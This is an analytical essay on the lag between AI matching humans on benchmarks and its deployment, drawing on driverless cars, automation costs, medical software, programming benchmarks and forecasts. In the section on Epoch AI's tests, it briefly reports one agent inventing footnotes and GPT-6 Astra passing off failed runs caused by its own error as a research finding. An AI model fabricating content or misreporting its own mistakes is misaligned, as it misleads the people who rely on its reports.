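Fatal crashes are so rare that proving a driverless car's safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. This follows the 3 ÷ p rule, where p is the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

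Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began offering the public rides without a driver in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has only just covered the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, which would be enough only if its cars had been in no fatal crashes.

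Less serious crashes are more common, so it takes less driving to compare their rates. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, and the result depends on which drivers count as comparable, but only a very large error could reverse a difference of that size. Waymo's cars therefore seem to be well past parity on injury crashes. The company had to launch its service before it could collect this evidence.

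Safe driving on city streets is weaker evidence that a driverless car will be safe on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

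When one person drives into a closed lane, the police don't take every other driver off the freeway. California's response makes more sense for Waymo because its cars run much the same software, so a fault in one may affect them all. A mistake by a driverless car therefore has a high m in the decision rule, even if the cars have a good average safety record. Other AI products that thousands of customers use at once have the same problem.

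Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through a cycle in which better software produced better data, which improved the software further. AlphaZero could go through that cycle in hours because losing a game harmed nobody. The process took more than two decades for driverless cars because developers had to limit how much they expanded testing at each stage. Simulated driving can help, but somebody still has to show that the simulation includes the unusual situations that cause trouble, such as a police car parked across a lane.

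### Set-up costs

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that AI would match workers and examined only whether it would be cheaper. They identified 420 tasks in American jobs that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for defects. For each task, they asked people familiar with the job how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years.

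Firms would not save money by automating most vision tasks. The tasks where they would save money account for only 23% of the pay for vision work. Because vision work is a small part of most jobs, that is about 0.4% of all pay in American businesses outside farming.

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bakery. Checking the quality of ingredients takes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 a year each spends about $14,000 a year on these checks. They estimate that a vision system to do the checks would require $1,765,000 of engineering work, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. With the engineering cost spread evenly over five years, the system would cost about $596,000 a year, which would pay for the ingredient checks of roughly 200 bakers. A bakery with five would lose money on the system even if it were perfectly accurate.

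Few firms are large enough to avoid this problem. In the model, a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, adds that automating the last 15% would not be worthwhile even for a firm with more than a million workers.

Sharing a system makes a much larger difference. If one system could do a given task for the whole American economy, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 88% of the pay for vision work. But a single system may not suit every customer. Software that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find cancer on ultrasound scans, although the official task descriptions group the two together. Firms may also refuse to share the data a supplier needs. One manufacturer in the study wanted software to identify replacement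 parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, but no outside developer would have had pictures of its whole catalogue.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the engineering costs come from a single project, which predicted trends over time and did not involve images. About 40% of the tasks also required higher accuracy than any in the data behind the cost formula. However, Svanberg and colleagues tested many alternatives. Changing one cost assumption at a time, including cutting engineering costs by 80%, raised the 23% to no more than 33%. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49%. Set-up costs therefore seem to rule out a great deal of automation, at least when each firm has to build its own system.

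Doing part of a task can be much cheaper than doing all of it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended the model to let firms choose how much of a task to automate. The main reason to stop short is that each further improvement in accuracy tends to cost more than the last. Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year for a task, and each halving of the AI's failure rate quadruples its cost:

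| Share of cases the AI can't handle | Yearly cost of the AI | Pay saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 | $80,000 | $78,000 |
| 10% | $8,000 | $90,000 | $82,000 |
| 5% | $32,000 | $95,000 | $63,000 |
| 2.5% | $128,000 | $97,500 | −$30,500 |

In this invented example, the firm does best by having people handle 10% of cases and would lose money by trying to automate nearly everything. It also needs a way to tell which cases to send to a person. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

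They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the pay for vision work, mostly by automating parts of tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because a firm that automates part of a task saves only part of the pay. Even so, it is not evidence of a rapid rise. In the 2024 model's fastest scenario, with costs halving every year, automation would have been worthwhile for half of vision work by 2026.

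### Falling prices

The price of using language models has fallen much faster than that. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with historical prices from April 2024 to late 2025. It calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, because a model with a low price per word can be expensive if it writes a lot before answering. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year.

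On a test of difficult science questions, the price of matching the highest-scoring group of models fell 31-fold a year, while the price of matching the lowest-scoring group fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A firm can therefore save a lot if its task needs only the ability that last year's models had, but its bill may not fall if it always needs the best model.

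The decision rule suggests that cheaper computing alone will often make little difference. In the first worked example, cutting the running cost from $1 to 10 cents lowers the total from $56 to $55.10. Expected mistakes account for $50 of each total, and cutting the error rate by one percentage point would save $10. Lower prices matter more if the firm spends the savings on having the model check its work several times, or if the task is worth only a few cents.

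Speed can matter as much as price. WaveNet, a speech generator that Google's DeepMind introduced in 2016, reached Google's voice assistant a year later, after engineers made it about 1,000 times faster.

The larger economic change from language models is lower set-up costs. OpenAI or Anthropic can sell the same model to a bakery, a law firm and a hospital, and each can start using it without collecting training data, so one system comes close to serving the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language skills seem to transfer between settings more easily than vision does, but they expect many firms to need models tailored to their own products. Low set-up costs help explain why office workers began using chatbots so quickly, while clinics were slower to adopt vision systems that required them to buy a camera and train staff.

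### Electric factories

Part of the work of setting up a new technology is reorganising the business around it. The standard historical example is electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened a central power station in 1882.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine, so owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them. Many of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which brought little benefit. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They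 also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, who had more independence in the new factories.

Electric motors matched steam engines early on, but the owner of a sound steam-powered factory still had no good reason to rebuild, and many of the gains had to wait for new buildings. Measuring whether a motor matched a steam engine would therefore have been little use in predicting how long adoption would take.

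The medical cases fit this history fairly well. The older mammography software was much worse than modern eye-screening software, but it spread much further, partly because it required less reorganisation.

The comparison is less convincing for office work. A factory owner had to replace expensive buildings and machinery, while a firm that wants to change how it writes reports mostly has to change habits and permissions. That can take years too, but the firm doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out.

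### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades, as those of electricity and computers did. They say people and organisations need time to learn how to use a technology, and safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are serious. As evidence, they cite their earlier review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Safety may be one reason, but the newer methods may also predict such behaviour little better, which would leave no reason to switch.

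AI may not be spreading faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, and many people who had tried AI used it very little.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that AI is less like personal computers than like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. It also notes that a survey of individuals leaves out the AI that companies build into their own software. The reply is right that trying a chatbot is more like trying a search engine than buying a computer. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of diffusion, and mainly disputes whether slow diffusion would make AI a normal technology.

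A more direct argument against the forecast of decades is that capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own use. AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and prepare documents for a regulator, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. Some evidence for this comes from programming. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

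The decision rule helps separate obstacles that AI can remove from those it can't. Cheaper programming lowers F, and better models lower e_AI. In the vision model, however, cutting engineering costs by 80% still left at least two-thirds of the work with people, because individual firms had too little of that work to justify the other costs. AI also can't shorten the wait for a five-year clinical outcome or decide for an insurer which losses to cover. It can suggest better experiments, and it may become reliable enough to change insurers' minds, but they will want to see its track record first.

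The table supports different sides at different stages. Consumer use can clearly spread in much less than a decade. Google Photos passed 100 million monthly users within five months of launch. About five months after AI Overviews launched in the United States, Google said they would reach more than a billion people a month. Substitution has been far slower where mistakes are serious. Radiologists have had detection software since 1998 and still read nearly every scan. But the oldest parity claim in the table is less than 12 years old, so none of these cases can yet show a lag of decades from parity.

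For office work, the estimated lag depends on how one extends a short trend. In surveys by Bick and colleagues, AI assisted with 4.1% of American working hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. That share would reach half of working hours in about eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage each year, or in about 35 years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the faster growth seems more plausible for the next few years, but fewer than two years of data aren't enough to show which estimate is right.

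Expert surveys are less useful for estimating the lag than they seem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper describes the second date as including economic deployment, which would imply a lag of 69 years. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so the gap reflects how people respond to different wordings more than how long deployment takes.

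### Published estimates by sector

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some of the few published estimates of deployment lags in particular fields, though they are more specific than the evidence behind them justifies. It says that programming assistants came into widespread use within one to four years of release, medical AI often needs three to five more years after matching human diagnosis, and driverless cars will still be in limited use in 2030.

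For programming, the report cites *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023), which examines why programmers use these tools and what difficulties they have, not how many programmers use them. The survey went by email to 10,530 people who had shown an interest in GitHub pages about Copilot or a rival, Tabnine, and 410 replied. Of these, 306 used Copilot, but people who follow a product's page are much more likely than other programmers to use it. The survey also took place in January 2023, about 19 months after Copilot's preview, so it could not have followed the tool for four years. Programming assistants probably did spread within four years, but this survey can't establish that.

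The statement about driverless cars comes from a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. The panel predicted that cultural resistance, the need for new infrastructure and opposition from regulators would hold back deployment. California's freeway ban is consistent with regulatory opposition, but the panel's estimate is still a forecast, and half a million rides a week is already a substantial service in the cities that have it.

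The medical estimate of three to five years is the easiest to test. The report's source is a 2022 Brookings article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis on why health care has been slow to adopt AI. If the estimate held for diabetic eye screening, where the parity claim dates from November 2016, the software should have been in widespread use by the end of 2021, but that year about 58 of every 100,000 diabetic patients in the large American study had an AI reading.

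## Whether benchmark results predict deployment

The estimate that medical AI needs three to five more years after matching human diagnosis uses a benchmark result as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest and can be used to forecast it. Economists have long used leading indicators to forecast recessions. They want indicators that change a fairly constant interval before the economy does, with few false alarms and few misses.

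The yield curve, which compares interest rates on short-term and long-term government debt, is a well-known indicator of recessions. Between 1955 and 2018, short-term rates rose above long-term ones before every American recession, with one false alarm in the 1960s. The recessions began anywhere from about six months to two years later, so even a good indicator leaves a lot of doubt about timing.

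### The record of parity claims

Judging by the dates in the comparison table, claims that AI has matched humans on a benchmark are much worse at predicting widespread use than the yield curve is at predicting recessions. This is true even if the 48% of radiologists who used AI in 2024 is rounded up to half.

| Requirement | Record of parity claims |
|---|---|
| Moves first | The claim came before the first product in one of eight tasks, and before widespread use in four of the five tasks that have reached it |
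| Steady interval | Widespread use came anywhere from about two years before the claim to more than nine years after it |
| Few false alarms | Of five claims that came before widespread use, two led to it within five years |
| Few misses | Nobody has a full count, but Google Translate and the older mammography software both spread without an earlier claim |

The most serious weakness is that the interval varies so much. A forecaster who predicted widespread use five years after every claim, which is near the middle of the range, would have been wrong by about three and a half years on average across the six tasks with usable dates. This test is generous because the five-year figure was chosen after the results were known, and because eye screening is counted as if it had reached widespread use in September 2026.

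Two of the five claims that AI had matched humans, those for photo search and office work, led to widespread use within five years. The claims for eye screening and radiology did not. Neither did the one for question answering, if its widespread use began with AI Overviews, but counting Google's use of BERT in search from 2019 would raise the total to three.

The success rate is almost unknown because there are so few cases. If two out of five independent claims succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 claims. These five are not even independent, since they came from a few large laboratories and mostly relied on the same advances in neural networks.

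There is also no comparison group. Showing that a parity claim makes adoption more likely would require knowing how often AI spreads while it is still worse than people. Translation, photo search and voice assistants suggest that this is common. If so, waiting for parity would have done little to help forecast the adoption of those products, because they were probably already on sale by then.

### The construct validity argument

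The contents of benchmarks may explain some of this record. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI benchmarks have too little of it to forecast effects on professional work. Their argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark needs a number at the end, preferably from an automatic check, so its designers favour tasks with clear right answers.
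2. The work that defines a profession depends on context and judgement, and competent people can disagree about how to do it.
3. The easier a task is to score, the less likely it is to resemble that work.
4. People who judge AI by its benchmark scores will therefore overestimate its effect on the profession.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is law. Sorting enquiries by area of law is easy to score because it has clear answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to score because it involves strategy, and two good lawyers might do it quite differently. Automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and too little to practical skills.

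The third step describes a tendency with exceptions. A computer can easily check whether a program passes a set of tests, yet programmers were among the first professionals to use AI heavily. Reading scans is also fairly easy to score and central to radiology, though Hinton's forecast about radiologists still failed.

The first three steps are not enough to support the fourth, because a test that measures the wrong thing can either overestimate or underestimate how useful a system is. Copilot and ChatGPT became popular despite unimpressive scores on programming and reading tests, so those scores underestimated demand. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that overestimates are more common, and they rely on uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's real work. They report that these studies generally find a modest benefit, mostly from helping professionals instead of replacing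 them.

Researchers at Epoch AI offer a more hopeful explanation for the gap. In 2016 few people working on language models expected them to do economically useful tasks, so researchers built tests that were cheap to run and only loosely related to real work. On this view the problem is that the benchmarks are old, and newer, more expensive ones can replace them.

GDPval, which OpenAI built from professionals' own work, is a good test of that view. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) judged that GDPval had already fallen short as a leading indicator, because models had matched the experts while AI's economic effects were still muted. That judgment came too soon, because OpenAI had published the first score above 50% only two months earlier. A leading indicator is supposed to move before the outcome, and some, such as the yield curve, need more than two months to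 be tested.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, defended GDPval on more modest grounds in an Epoch AI podcast. He said a high score shows that AI can do tasks like those in the test, which are self-contained and come with the necessary documents. He compared them to fixing bugs. AI's ability to fix bugs has changed how programmers spend their day without automating the profession, and people in other office jobs might expect something similar.

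Tom Adamczewski, an engineer on the same team, was less sure that better tests would close the gap. In 2020, he would have expected a system that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, to have far larger economic effects than it did. He thought long, complicated work might be inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark. That seems fair given the record so far, though researchers have only recently begun trying to build benchmarks from whole projects.

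On one such attempt, the Remote Labor Index, the best agents still completed less than 5% of freelance projects to a professional standard in mid-2026, up from 2.5% in late 2025, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. These low scores fit employment surveys, which show no large-scale substitution of AI for workers, better than GDPval's high scores do. But any very hard test would fit while substitution is rare, so the index will be shown to be a leading indicator only if its scores rise and substitution follows.

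### Programming scores and programmers' work

Programming offers the most direct comparisons between benchmark scores and real work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20%.

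The leading models of that period could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported faults and feature requests from real software projects. These developers were slower with AI, even though a forecaster could reasonably have expected the models to speed up similar work. They already knew where to look in their own code, and they had to check and correct what the AI wrote. The result applies to a small group of experts using early-2025 tools, and its margin of error runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown.

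METR then had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from the trial's projects on its own. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to be added to the projects' official code. It lacked things such as adequate tests of its own, documentation or tidy formatting. In a later study, project maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected about half.

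METR also repeated the developer trial with newer tools. In February 2026, it estimated that AI made returning developers about 18% faster and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought this had probably led the trial to understate the benefit, and began redesigning the experiment. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence of adoption, and it appeared before anyone had shown a clear time saving.

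In the same month, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure leading models. It had audited problems that its models often failed and found that more than half had faulty tests, many of which rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce the original fixes. Because memorised answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, a small change near the top of the scale no longer revealed much about ability.

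In June 2026, Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode, a stricter test of whether a project's maintainer would merge the AI's work (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Graders use hidden tests and a list of requirements written by maintainers to check whether the change works and follows the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

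Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. The new tasks require larger changes, and more of the requirements are "blocking", meaning that failing one reduces the task's score to zero. The instructions also leave more for the model to work out. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a related part of the program, where a careful programmer would also look for it and fix it.

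| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the older version of the benchmark and by almost 28 on the new one. A buyer who relied on the older version might have thought the cheaper of two models was nearly as good, and found out otherwise only after giving it larger jobs. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1%.

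A solution that passes every blocking requirement can still lose points on others, so these percentages are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. FrontierCode also has no human baseline. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, partly because reviewers found problems in the accepted version. Some human contributors would therefore probably fail too, and 100% may be a higher standard than programmers meet in practice.

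### Work that an employer would accept

Other office work also raises the question of where to set the standard. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that rated AI's work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that a manager could use it without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9 ("superior") never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. AI might have been good enough in 2025 for a firm that needs routine summaries, but not yet for one that sells expert advice.

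Epoch AI has tried to avoid an arbitrary standard by holding AI agents to the one it uses for its own work. In a February 2026 test for its newsletter, researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his job. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the predictions were wrong. Another wrote an article from supplied data, but after giving it about forty comments over two rounds, Ho concluded that he would rather start again. The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. An agent copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes.

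In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to more of Epoch AI's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but every piece of their work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

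Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates the task. The result led directly to deployment because the test applied the same standard that the employer used to decide whether to automate. Such a test is an excellent guide for that employer, but it gives hardly any advance warning of deployment.

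*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Epoch AI's index of general ability did not predict this gap, since the two models are about equal on it.

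Fable 5.2's 82% is also well above the 65% its predecessor scored a month earlier. If the tasks were comparable, quality improved a lot while the number of tasks the organisation could hand over completely stayed the same. Such progress could look slow for a long time and then seem sudden, when many tasks reach the required standard within a short period. However, one small research organisation is a poor sample of employers, and its standards for published work may be higher than most.

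### Tests across many occupations

Two studies from the summer of 2026 examined economic benchmarks on a larger scale. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) aimed to cover the whole American labour market more cheaply. It used one AI model to write realistic requests from workers and another to judge the answers, then compared ten models' results with GDPval for 43 occupations.

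The average rank correlation between the two tests was 0.67, where 1 would mean they ranked the models in exactly the same order and 0 would mean no relation. This is impressive given that Wan and colleagues estimate their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000. But the correlation is between two benchmarks, and both could rank models correctly without predicting where people will use them.

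The same study has more relevant evidence on use. Wan and colleagues had an AI model play the part of a worker, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each. They classed a task as promising if the total saving was at least 25%, and then checked whether people used Anthropic's Claude for it:

| Prediction for the task | Noticeable Claude use | Little or no use |
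|---|---|---|
| Saves at least 25% of the time | 1,478 tasks | 5,681 tasks |
| Saves less than 25% | 539 tasks | Not given |

The method picked out 73% of the tasks that people used Claude for, but 79% of the tasks it picked had little or no use. Its predicted savings were therefore unreliable as forecasts of immediate use.

Some of those mistaken predictions may come true later. An architect could use a chatbot to summarise contract clauses and an online merchant could use one to reconcile bank statements, but few people seemed to use Claude for either. The study set its cut-off for noticeable use at 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website, or one conversation in 40,000. Everyone in a small occupation could use Claude for a task without meeting that cut-off, and the count leaves out other chatbots. For tasks with little predicted saving, the simulated workers often mentioned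 physical work, private data or company software that a chatbot could not reach. These obstacles depend on the workplace, so a test of the model alone would miss them.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether economic benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks do not. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 versions of AI models with scores on each of twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together.

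One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and models released later tended to score higher on it. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. An average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in a held-out economic score. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so a single average loses some information. But that gain disappeared with some other statistical methods, and it was about as large for the non-economic benchmarks.

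A new parity claim on an economic benchmark may therefore add little to what a general ranking already showed. The link with release dates is another problem for forecasters, because scores and AI use have both risen since 2022, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Comparing tasks at the same date would give better evidence, by showing whether use grew faster where scores had improved more. Zhu's study could not test this because it had no data on use.

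### Expert forecasts

Asking experts when deployment will happen might avoid the problems with scores, but only if the question is about deployment. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the forecasts for human-level AI and full automation of labour were 69 years apart, but both questions were about feasibility. One covered every task and the other every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, consistent answers would have been much closer together.

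The previous year's survey confirms that the gap does not measure adoption time. In that 2022 survey, the median dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The gap shrank by 35 years in the next survey, but nothing happened in between that could have made adoption that much faster.

Forecasting questions have the same weakness as benchmarks. Their writers need answers that nobody can dispute, so they often choose exam scores. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Metaculus, a site where forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%. The question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The forecast may well be right, but it doesn't predict when firms will hand work to machines.

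Most of the resolved forecasting questions are also about scores. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters in a later AI Digest survey significantly underestimated how much AI would improve on a cybersecurity benchmark during 2025. They also underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue, which is closer to a measure of adoption.

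The institute's newer panel asks experts about both capabilities and adoption. Its median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. In the surveys by Bick and colleagues, the share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing at the percentage rate of the previous two years, it will reach about 19% by the end of 2030. The forecast therefore looks reasonable so far, but no one can score it for another four years.

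Ho attached dates to his forecasts for the three tasks from his own job. He gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding the website by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for moving the article between sites. The dates by which he gave each task a 50% chance ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. If AI fails at all three by the end of 2026, that will only weakly support his judgement, because a much more pessimistic forecaster would have expected the same result. His own figures imply a 77% chance of it, assuming the tasks are independent (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90).

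### Other signals

Several other measurements are more relevant than benchmark scores to the decisions firms and regulators make. Each helps with a different stage of deployment.

| Signal | What it helps to predict | Lead in known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Price per acceptable result | Whether a firm would save money | Not established |
| Uplift study | Whether users will benefit | Short, because the study needs a working product |
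| Permission to work unsupervised | Whether substitution can begin | Immediate for some patients in eye screening, but use was still low years later |
| Payment code or extra fee | Whether clinics can afford to use a product | About seven years from payment (2001) to 74% of mammograms (2008), but almost no growth in eye screening in two years |
| Hours of use | Later effects on jobs and output | Not yet known |

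The price per task can mislead unless it takes account of failures. The Decoder reports on a test of office work in which the cost of a task ranged from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had the best results but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The more useful figure is:

price per acceptable result = (price per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that are acceptable

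At $31 an attempt and a 3% success rate, each fully solved task costs more than $1,000, even if checking is free. If the success rate rose to 60% at the same price, the cost would fall to about $52. A forecaster could track the cost per solved task and compare it with what people charge for the same work. This cost can fall quickly, because prices and failure rates often fall together. But it would not have predicted the slow uptake of eye screening, where the AI reading was already cheap.

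Uplift studies are better at predicting benefits than adoption. The older mammography software did well in early trials but not in everyday use. In METR's first trial, by contrast, AI slowed the developers down but they believed it had helped, and people decide whether to keep using a tool partly on that belief. An uplift study is therefore most useful to an employer or health service that will act on the measured result, whatever its staff believe.

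If the law requires a doctor to read every scan, a forecaster can safely rule out software replacing that reading until the law changes, however well the software scores. A forecaster can conclude much less once a regulator permits software to work unsupervised. American clinics were still making little use of eye-screening software five years after the FDA first authorised it.

Payment also seems to predict deployment mainly when the customer already does the task. The extra fee for mammography software rewarded work that radiologists were already doing, whereas clinics still had to start a new service to use the billing code for AI eye screening.

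Data on hours of use arrive too late to predict when the first products will appear, but they may help predict the substitution of AI for workers. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. A shift to handing over whole tasks could be an early sign of larger effects on employment. Total hours could miss this shift, because a worker who gives an agent a complete job may spend less time with AI than one who discusses every paragraph with a chatbot. Surveys would need to measure how much of each task people delegate and whether they check the result.
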